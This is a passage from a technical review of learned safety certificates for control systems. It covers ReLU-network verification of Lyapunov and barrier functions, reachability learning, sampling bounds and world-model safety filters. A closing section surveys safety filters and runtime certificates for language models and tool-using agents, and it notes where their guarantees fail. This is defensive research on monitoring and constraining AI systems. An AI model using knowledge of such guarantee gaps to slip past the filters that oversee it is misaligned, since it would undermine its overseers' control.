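Exact enumeration uses the structure of ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, y). Each neuron switches on or off along a boundary, and between these boundaries the network is linear. For example, eight first-layer neurons whose boundaries all pass through the origin divide the plane into 16 wedges. Yarbrough and colleagues' program starts in one region and crosses each face into the neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. To prove that a Lyapunov function is positive, the program only has to check the corners of each region, because a linear function takes its minimum at a corner. For the decrease condition, the program only has to bound the equation of motion, again with splitting, because the function's gradient is constant within a region.

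Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying such a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm for ruling out violations, including enumeration, takes exponential time on some networks. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the worst case allows. The program listed 6.4 million regions of a policy network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, though it did not verify a certificate on them.

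Satisfiability solvers check a logical formula that describes a counterexample to the certificate. If the solver shows that no state satisfies the formula, the certificate is valid. Solvers such as dReal handle general nonlinear equations but slow down quickly as networks grow. Vertovec and colleagues verified two networks in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks and timed out on two others.

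dReal also works with a numerical tolerance. Close to an equilibrium, a Lyapunov function and its rate of decrease are both nearly zero, so the solver can't distinguish a valid function from a slightly invalid one. Tools based on dReal therefore leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a radius of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Hyperlyve leaves out a much smaller one, extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction. The decrease condition outside the neighbourhood cannot prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, so the designer has to cover the last part in another way, for instance by linearising.

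Mixed-integer programming, a related method, represents each ReLU neuron with a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Clement et al. and Li et al. both use it. The equation of motion must also be written in this form, so Clement et al. first train a ReLU network to imitate the machine under its backup policy.

### What researchers have verified

| Certificate and system | State variables | Neurons per layer | Time | Share certified |
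|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural CBFs, six benchmarks including a cart-pole (Vertovec and colleagues) | 2 to 4 | From 64, 64 to 128, 256, 128 | 1.7 s to 36 min | 100% of the region examined |
| Lyapunov function, Lorenz system (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 3 | 24, 24 | 43 s | 100% of the region examined |
| Lyapunov function, robot arm with a neural controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 53 min | 100% of the region examined |
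| Lyapunov function, epidemic model (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 77 s | 100% of the region examined |
| Value function, pendulum (Clement and colleagues) | 2 | 32, 32 | 108 s | 97% of the backup policy's safe states |
| Value function, cart-pole (Clement and colleagues) | 4 | 32, 32 | 33 min | 45% of the backup policy's safe states |
| Value function, robot arm (Clement and colleagues) | 6 | 32, 32 | 29 min | 70% of the backup policy's safe states |
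| Q-functions, four tasks (Li and colleagues) | 2 to 4 | Two branches of 32, 32 | Not reported | Safe-set size of 0.47 to 0.69 |

The times for Vertovec and colleagues cover only verification, while those for Yarbrough and colleagues and for Clement and colleagues include training. The last column also mixes different quantities. For the CBFs and Lyapunov functions, 100% means that the inequalities hold throughout the region examined. Clement and colleagues instead estimate what share of the states that the backup policy can keep safe are in the verified set.

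The largest verified state dimension in the table is ten, for a model of a disease spreading between ten groups. This is an easy case that does not need a neural network, because a suitably weighted sum of the infection levels is a Lyapunov function if the disease dies out because recovery outpaces infection. The robot arm has four state variables but took about 40 times as long. Its verification alone took 143 seconds, and two leading general-purpose verifiers did not finish within an hour. The largest network among the neural CBFs had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons and took 145 seconds.

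Trajectories can leave a region even when a certificate is valid throughout it, so the certificate does not make the whole region safe or stable. In the system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, a trajectory from x₁ = 5, x₂ = 10 leaves the verified square almost at once, and x₁ reaches about 4,050 before it returns. Yarbrough and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as asymptotic stability throughout the region. The verified function proves convergence only for states where its value is below its minimum on the region's edge, since trajectories from these states cannot reach the edge.

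Vertovec and colleagues' formula has a similar gap, because it does not require h to be negative on the outer faces of the region. In one of their examples, the region ends at x₂ = −2, where x₂ falls by at least 3.5 per second under any command. A safe set that touched this face would pass the check without being control invariant. Requiring h to be negative on the outer faces closes the gap.

### Finding whole regions of counterexamples

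In Clement and colleagues' experiments, the search for violations was often the slow part of the cycle. A gradient-based search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points, so it may miss violations elsewhere. The computationally intensive verifier then starts too early and finds a counterexample, and the network needs more training.

Their alternative searches for regions where the certificate is violated. They sample states across the whole state space, label each one as a violation or not, and train many randomised decision trees to predict the labels. Each tree divides the space into boxes, and the boxes that the trees agree on form a map of where the certificate fails. The program draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains on the real violations. Errors in the map don't affect the guarantee, because the mixed-integer solver still produces the final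 proof.

For the robot arm, this raised the certified share from 49% to 70% and cut the average time from 133 to 29 minutes. On a model of a small racing car, the gradient-based search produced no verified certificate within 150 minutes, while the new method certified 62% in 29 minutes. Uniform random sampling did not succeed on the robot arm within 5,000 training iterations. For the cart-pole, the certified share fell slightly, from 45.9% to 45.0%, although Clement and colleagues claim larger certified regions on all benchmarks. They attribute the drop to curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly. Each figure is an average of three runs, and in some cases the results varied widely between runs.

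The proof applies to the ReLU model of the machine under its backup policy. The filter's safety theorem assumes this model is exact at every state in the safe set. The model cannot be exact for the pendulum, whose equation of motion contains a sine. Clement and colleagues note that a margin based on a Lipschitz constant could absorb the error, but they did not include one.

They also tested the racing car's filter in a detailed simulator with randomly placed obstacles and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. In five runs, the car collided every time with the nominal controller, four times with the backup policy alone, and never with the filter. The theorem rules out collisions under the backup policy if the car starts in the safe set and the model is right, so at least one of these premises failed. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state was outside the safe set, which the proof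 does not cover. The evidence for the filter's success is therefore the five runs, which at 95% confidence are compatible with a collision rate of up to 45%.

### Verifying a function of state and command

A filter that uses V has to predict the next state before it can judge a command. Li and colleagues avoid this by training a function Q(x, u) that rates the command directly. Written so that Q ≥ 0 means safe, their conditions are:

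- If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
- If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then at the next state there is some command u′ with Q ≥ 0.

If both conditions hold, a filter that always applies a command with Q ≥ 0 keeps the machine safe. The filter runs without a model of the machine, but verification needs one because the second condition refers to the next state.

It is hard to verify that some command satisfies the condition at every state, because the solver would have to consider all commands at each one. Li and colleagues train a second network that proposes a command u′, and they verify the condition for its proposals. If verification succeeds, it proves that a suitable command always exists. It may fail simply because the second network chose poorly, even though a suitable command exists.

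When they used an ordinary network for Q, verification left an empty safe set in all four tasks. They therefore built Q from two branches, one for the state and one for the state and command together, and multiplied the outputs. This matches the structure of the barrier condition, in which the command multiplies a quantity that depends on the state. The safe sets then ranged in size from 0.65 to 0.78 before the final verification and from 0.47 to 0.69 after it. They prove that the verified sets meet the two conditions for the encoded model. They compared this design with the ordinary network only experimentally, on four small tasks, and do not prove that multiplication prevents the set from collapsing.

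### Training towards a conservative answer

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a neural network V(τ, x), where τ is the time remaining. Let c(x) be the current safety margin, and define the residual

r = ∂V/∂τ − max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d)

The exact value function satisfies r ≤ 0 and V ≤ c everywhere, and at least one of these is an equality at each state. DeepReach penalises deviations in both directions equally, so the network may overestimate safety as easily as underestimate it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepReach's V was too high at 53% of states on a six-dimensional aircraft pursuit problem.

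Conservative DeepReach uses the fact that the two inequalities are enough for safety. Any function that satisfies both everywhere, and equals c when no time remains, lies at or below the true value function. Such a function may classify safe states as unsafe, but never the reverse. The method makes three changes.

1. They write V as c minus τ times a positive network output, which guarantees V ≤ c for any weights.
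2. The main part of the loss penalises r only when it exceeds −ε, so a training error smaller than ε still leaves r ≤ 0.
3. Another part requires that, at each state, either r is close to −ε or V is close to c. When they removed this part and the other term that limits how far r may fall, the network classified every state as unsafe.

By the main theorem, the exact solution of the equation with margin ε lies below the true value function by at most ετ. In the pursuit problem, ε was 0.02 and the horizon was 1, so the exact solution would lie at most 0.02 below the true value, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. A second result covers trained networks. If r ≤ δ everywhere, every state where V exceeds δ times the horizon is safe for that horizon. If r ≤ −ε everywhere, the conclusion also holds when model error changes the max-min term by up to ε.

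For the trained network, only V ≤ c is proved. Givens and colleagues checked r at 200,000 random points per system, and 1% to 3% of them violated the inequalities, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach. From these samples they derived a δ that holds for 99% of the sampled distribution with 99.9% confidence. The theorem requires a δ that holds everywhere, and even then its guarantee would cover only the stated horizon.

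Conservative DeepReach improves substantially on DeepReach in some tests. In a three-dimensional version of the pursuit problem, DeepReach's filter allowed collisions in 4.6% of runs against a simple pursuer, while Conservative DeepReach's allowed none. Raising DeepReach's threshold for intervention also eliminated the collisions, but the filter then intervened 60% to 80% more often. Conservative DeepReach loses its advantage in size in the six-dimensional version, where the two methods' unsafe sets are practically the same size when both miss at most 1% of unsafe states.

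### What sampling can establish

The pursuit networks have three layers of 512 neurons, which makes them far larger than the verified networks in the table. Designers often test certificates of this size on random states instead of verifying them. Suppose they draw 3,000 independent states and find no violation. If more than 0.1% of the distribution violated the inequality, the chance of this result would be less than 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% violates it.

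The method is attractive because the calculation does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. Tighter limits require proportionally more samples, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. An invariance proof would require a limit of zero, which no finite number of samples can achieve.

In counterexample-guided training, states used for training are no longer independent tests, so each new candidate certificate needs fresh samples. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad certificate passes by luck. If the designer tests 20 candidates on 3,000 samples each, and every candidate violates the inequality on slightly more than 0.1% of the distribution, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping that probability below 5% requires about 6,000 samples per test.

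### Why a tiny violating region can matter

Random sampling estimates how much of the state space violates the inequality, but the risk depends on how often the machine enters the violating region. Suppose a robot moves in a 10 m by 10 m area with a drop along one side. The learned safe set is correct except along 10 cm of the edge, where it extends 10 cm over the drop. This faulty patch covers 0.01% of the area, and 3,000 random samples have a 74% chance of missing it.

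If the robot's target lies beyond the drop, the policy keeps steering the robot towards the edge, and a CBF-QP filter lets it slide along the edge to the point nearest the target. If the patch lies on that route, the robot reaches it in every run. A policy trained with the filter in the loop may even learn to steer towards such patches, because a shortcut through the forbidden region may earn more reward.

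In Givens and colleagues' six-dimensional pursuit problem, Conservative DeepReach misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states, or about 4 in 100,000 of all states. Yet 7.8% of runs from starting states known to be safe ended in a collision when a learned adversary controlled the pursuer. The filter intervenes only at the edge of its estimated safe set, so the adversary drives the aircraft to where the errors matter most. Errors in the network's gradient may also contribute, since the filter takes its evasive command from that gradient and the misclassification rate does not measure its accuracy.

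Designers can sample complete runs instead of single states. If 3,000 independent runs of the filtered machine contain no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such runs would contain one. Sampling runs accounts for which states the policy reaches, but like a conformal bound, the result holds only for the policy, filter and starting conditions tested. A verified certificate would still be valid if the designer retrained the policy.

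## High-dimensional states and camera input

Grid computations are practical for up to about five state variables, and researchers have verified neural certificates for robots with up to about six. A humanoid robot with 25 joints has 50 joint angles and velocities, and a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. Researchers have built filters for systems this large by simplifying the model, by assuming an exact model that a computer can simulate quickly, or by doing without a proof.

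### What an error margin costs

Suppose the true safe set is a ball, and a learned function estimates the distance to its surface with an error of up to 1% of the radius. To keep only states that are certainly safe, the designer has to discard an outer shell of that thickness. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so 0.99ⁿ of the original volume remains.

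| Dimensions | Volume lost with a 1% margin | Volume lost with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 80 | 55% | 99.98% |

A cube loses the same shares of its volume if the safety requirement limits all its coordinates. If the requirement limits only one of 80 coordinates, a 1% margin removes 1% of the volume. The loss depends on how many directions the safe set restricts, so a drone that only has to stay below a ceiling is an easier case, even if it has many state variables.

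Random tests also become less informative. In 80 dimensions, more than half of all random states in the ball lie in the outermost 1% of the radius, and almost none lie within half the radius of the center, where the machine may spend most of its time.

### Filtering a simpler model

A designer can write the barrier for a reduced-order model, which contains only the variables that matter for the constraint, such as the position of the robot's body. The filter corrects the motion of this model, and a tracking controller makes the full robot follow it. The guarantee requires a bound on how far the robot can deviate from the model.

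For a simple machine, one can prove such a bound by solving a game in which the reduced model moves to widen the gap between them and the machine moves to close it. Suppose the reduced model is a point that moves at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the real vehicle accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². After the point reverses at full speed, the vehicle needs one second to match its new velocity, and their relative position changes by 1 m in that time. If the vehicle was 0.5 m behind the point before the reversal, it ends up 0.5 m behind in the new direction. The vehicle can therefore stay within 0.5 m of the point indefinitely, so a filter that keeps the point 0.5 m from a wall also protects the vehicle. But the vehicle needs only 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, so using the reduced model wastes space.

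This game has only two state variables, the gap and the vehicle's speed. For a humanoid, it would need at least as many as the full robot has, which brings back the problem the reduced model was meant to avoid. Engineers can measure the tracking error instead, but the bound then holds only for conditions like those in which they measured it.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows how such a bound enters the proof. The filter imposes the constraints on a reduced state y, whose motion under the reduced command v is

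ẏ = f(y) + g(y)v + d

The term d is the mismatch between the commanded motion and what the full robot does. Treating d as a disturbance makes this an input-to-state safety problem, in which a slightly larger set stays invariant and the enlargement grows with the square of the disturbance. Suppose the reduced model is a hand that moves at the commanded velocity, with h its distance from an obstacle, a filter gain of 2 per second and ε = 0.05. If the hand's velocity deviates by at most 0.1 m/s, the hand can enter the forbidden region by at most 2.5 cm. If a stumble raises the deviation to 0.5 m/s, the limit becomes 62.5 cm. The theorem converts a bound on d into a bound on the violation, but the bound on d has to come from an analysis of the full robot or from measurements.

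*CBF-RL* (2025) uses even simpler models to train a humanoid's walking policy. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier is the gap between two circles, one around the robot and one around the obstacle. For stairs, the model describes only the position of the swinging foot. The experiments compare policies trained with the filter, with and without a barrier term added to the reward, and test them with the filter on and off. No invariance theorem applies when the filter is off, so the only evidence of good behaviour is the test results. Even with the filter on, the barriers do not cover balance, because the reduced models leave it out, so the robot can avoid an obstacle and still fall over.

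### A learned backup policy inside a proof

Backup control barrier functions keep the full model and avoid the grid by simulating a backup policy from the current state. The size of their safe set depends on how good the backup policy is, so Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a neural network as the backup policy in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. The network does not need to be verified, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated backup trajectory succeeds. The only part that needs a proof in advance is the small base set where the trajectory must end and a linear controller takes over.

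In the first phase of training, the backup policy learns to reach the base set quickly, because the filter simulates only a fixed period. A trajectory that gets there safely in N steps scores βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and one that violates the constraint first scores zero. In the second phase, the task policy learns with the filter attached as its last layer. The learning algorithm can differentiate through the filter's quadratic program, so the policy adapts to the filter's corrections.

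The main theorem covers any task policy. If the machine starts in the safe set and the model is deterministic and exact, the constraint holds at every sampling time, and also between sampling times if the control rate is fast enough. This guarantee does not require either training phase to succeed. A poor backup policy only shrinks the safe set. However, the filter differentiates the simulated trajectory with respect to its starting state, and switching from the network to the linear controller can make this derivative discontinuous.

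The largest system is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Its task is to follow a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m without crossing a ceiling at 3 m. With a learned backup policy, the filter kept the quadrotor below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, with a position error of 0.59 m. A hand-designed backup policy was equally safe, but the error was 1.34 m. The learned policy could recover from 69% of the sampled states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. Each command took 0.62 milliseconds to compute. A version with two additional walls also completed all its episodes without a violation.

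When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, every episode became unsafe, so a policy that learns with a filter in the loop may depend on it completely. Adding the filter only after training preserved safety, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse.

On a smaller lane-keeping task with three state variables, model predictive shielding violated the limits in 2.2% of episodes, although it also has a safety proof under suitable assumptions. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations to the sampled-data deployment, and a theorem about a type of filter does not automatically cover a particular implementation.

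Ten variables are still far fewer than a humanoid's 50 or more. Computation for the most demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of variables, so going from 10 to 50 would multiply it by 125. That may be feasible, whereas a 50-dimensional grid is not. The need for an exact model is a bigger obstacle, since small errors in modeling a foot's contact with the ground can change the whole motion. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware, under model uncertainty or with constraints that depend on perception.

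### Value functions learned by reinforcement learning

If the designer gives up the proof, reinforcement learning can estimate the reachability value function from sampled transitions. A common method trains a network Q(x, u) towards the target

(1 − λ)c(x) + λ·min{ c(x), max_u′ Q(x′, u′) }

where c is the safety margin, x′ is the next state, and the discount factor λ is slightly below 1. Discounting no longer guarantees convergence when a neural network stores the values.

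Even an exact solution of the discounted equation can overestimate safety. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, and −1 afterward. The discounted value is 1 − 2λᵏ, which for λ = 0.99 is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away. At 15 commands per second, a filter that intervenes at zero would therefore not act until the failure was less than 4.6 seconds away, when it could no longer be prevented. A larger λ or a positive intervention threshold reduces this error.

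In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a fixed final time, where the value equals the current margin, so they do not need a discount. They divide the horizon into short windows and train a separate network for each. After training each network, they freeze it and use it as the starting point for the preceding window.

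The method also avoids differentiating the network, because its derivatives are unreliable where the value function has kinks. If the command enters the equation of motion linearly, the best command in continuous time lies at the actuator limits, such as full braking or full acceleration. For each actuator, the program predicts the next state under both limits and compares the values of the two states. A policy network then learns to imitate the better choice. The program treats disturbances the same way, but selects the worse choice. In discrete time, the best command may lie between the limits, so the result is not exactly optimal even if training succeeds.

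The 80-dimensional test has one uncontrolled variable and 79 that respond to it, each with its own actuator. Of the states that cannot reach the target, the network wrongly classified 2.1% as able to reach it. This is a demanding test of training, but easier than an 80-dimensional robot. The system splits into small parts, which lets the researchers know the exact answer, and the task is to reach a target instead of avoiding a danger.

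A quadrotor with 13 state variables that must fly through a gate is closer to a real filtering problem. The learned safe set covered 3.73% of the state space and wrongly included 0.14% of the states from which the learned policy failed. Because most of the state space is unsafe, these wrongly included states make up a few per cent of the learned safe set. With an intervention threshold above zero, a statistical test supported a set covering 3.65% of the state space, in which at most 1% of states lead to a violation.

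In another experiment, two cars with five state variables each had to pass through a bottleneck. From typical starting positions, 286 of 100,000 runs failed. The statistical test reduced the learned set from 4.99% to 3.76% of the whole state space's volume. A ten-dimensional ball would lose the same fraction of its volume if its radius shrank by only 2.8%.

The form of the function can rule out some errors. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, builds V much as Conservative DeepReach does, by subtracting a learned, non-negative correction from the current safety margin, here the distance to the nearest obstacle. The predicted safe set can then never overlap a detected obstacle, however badly the network performs. But if the correction is too small, the filter still classifies a vehicle as safe when it is moving too fast to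 stop. Derajić trained such barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables.

### Racing with 16,000 inputs

Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for model racing cars. Its input is a 128 × 128-pixel black-and-white overhead image of the nearby track and a few measurements such as speed and steering angle. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds, at average speeds above 9 m/s, the filtered car never collided, even on tracks it had not seen in training. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. With only 50 trials, the filtered car's true collision rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

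The physical car then completed ten laps at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision, while the unfiltered controller collided three times on its first lap. A laptop drew the picture from a map of the track made during a slow first lap and the car's position measured by a motion-capture system, so the picture was not a camera image. The test shows that a value network can handle a large input, but once the track is known, the state behind that input is only a few numbers, which the filter received almost without error.

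### Filters in the latent space of a world model

A camera image does not directly show position or speed, and for some failures nobody can write down the right variables. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must not spill sweets from an open bag. The paper's latent safety filter uses a world model, which is a set of neural networks that compress images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predict how an action changes it.

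1. They record images and actions, including failures, and train the world model on them.
2. People or a simulator label the images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates the reachability value function, with the classifier as the safety margin. It practises entirely inside the world model, so it causes no further spills. In one of the experiments, each imagined run starts from a real image and lasts 25 steps, because predictions drift over longer periods.
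4. At runtime, the world model predicts the latent state after the proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, the filter passes the action. Otherwise, it applies the learned safety policy.

The first test of the method used a simulated car whose exact safe set could be computed. The safety policy that used images avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A policy trained with the same algorithm but given the true state succeeded from 246. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

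Training for the hardware test used 1,300 recorded trajectories of a robot arm with two cameras. For a policy that tended to grasp the bag by the wrong end, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 with 15 runs per condition. In all but one of the remaining failures, less than 5% of the bag's contents fell out. The filter also did not interfere with a well-trained policy. This is a clear improvement, but spills still occurred in about a quarter of the filtered runs, which is far from invariance.

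Later work changes how these filters intervene and what they enforce. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura et al., 2025) shows that existing latent value functions are unsuitable for gradual correction. One difficulty is that the margin comes from a classifier, which only has to get the sign right, so its output may jump at the edge of the failure set instead of changing gradually as the state approaches it. A modified training method allowed smooth filtering and doubled the task-completion rate compared with switching filters. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify at runtime which failure to avoid by supplying an image of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a written instruction instead, and reports fewer violations and partial transfer to instructions not seen in training.

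The choice of image encoder also matters. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five pre-trained encoders in four simulated environments. Adjusting the encoder while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance. But it also changes the latent state, so a world model trained on the old encoding no longer matches it.

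### Why invariance in latent space need not hold in the world

A proof that the value function keeps the latent state in its safe set forever would cover only the networks' own predictions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy write that a robot with such a filter "will try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world". For the proof to hold on the real robot, the latent state would have to distinguish safe from unsafe situations, the world model would have to predict correctly, and the classifier would have to recognise every failure.

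*Different states can look alike.* A single photograph of a wall 5 m away looks the same whether the vehicle approaches at 4 m/s or 5 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 4 m to stop from the lower speed and 6.25 m from the higher. If both situations produce the same latent state, any filter must treat them the same, although only the first is safe. Several consecutive images reveal the speed, but they may not reveal worn brakes. A latent state learned from images may omit braking force, whereas a designer who includes it in the state can estimate it and allow for the uncertainty.

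Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With colour and infrared cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem clearly, because most images were safe. A simple classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

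Training the world model to predict infrared images from colour images partly solved the problem. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera, so it had learned what to do. However, it still could not see the temperature and intervened earlier than necessary, at widely varying temperatures.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the world model predicted a failure probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. In the test, it allowed 14%. Because calibration can make a poorly informed filter more cautious but cannot supply the missing information, the robot could carry out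 only 18% of harmless pouring movements with an empty bottle, compared with 60% when it also had a touch sensor.

*The world model can be wrong on unfamiliar input.* In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data contained no examples of a robot entering a certain failure region. When the robot approached the region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Such errors make the filter overestimate safety where it has no data. Missing data can also make a filter too conservative. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a world model on a car that never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

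A filter can allow for prediction errors by assuming the worst outcome within a set of possible next latent states. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that this improves safety in a block-pouring task, even when the only uncertainty comes from limited observations and an imperfect model. The benefit depends on the set containing the actual next state. The designer can calibrate the set on recorded runs, but has no proof that it covers new situations. The network-verification method that bounds a position estimate for every small change to an image does not solve this problem, because a new object or different lighting can change an image far more.

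*The failure labels are learned.* A classifier may miss a kind of failure that never occurred in the training images, and then the value function does not mark it as unsafe. Automatic labelling with vision-language models makes it easier to cover many kinds of failure, but adds the labelling model's mistakes.

### Filters for language models

Some researchers treat a language model's internal activations as the state and apply the same methods to its output. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses a learned safety value function to decide when to replace a proposed action with one from a recovery policy. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove under stated conditions that the internal state keeps a fixed distance from the edge of a region that a classifier rates as non-toxic. Their proof covers the classifier's region, not the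 meaning of the text, and they tested the method on a small model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) disclaims a worst-case guarantee, because later processing can still turn an apparently safe internal state into unsafe text. For agents that use software tools, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives a statistical bound on the risk of irreversible harm, which holds with a chosen confidence for every controller the filter admits. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) claims a formal guarantee for a wheeled robot that takes its commands from a language model. That guarantee concerns the robot's motion, so it requires no proof about the language model.
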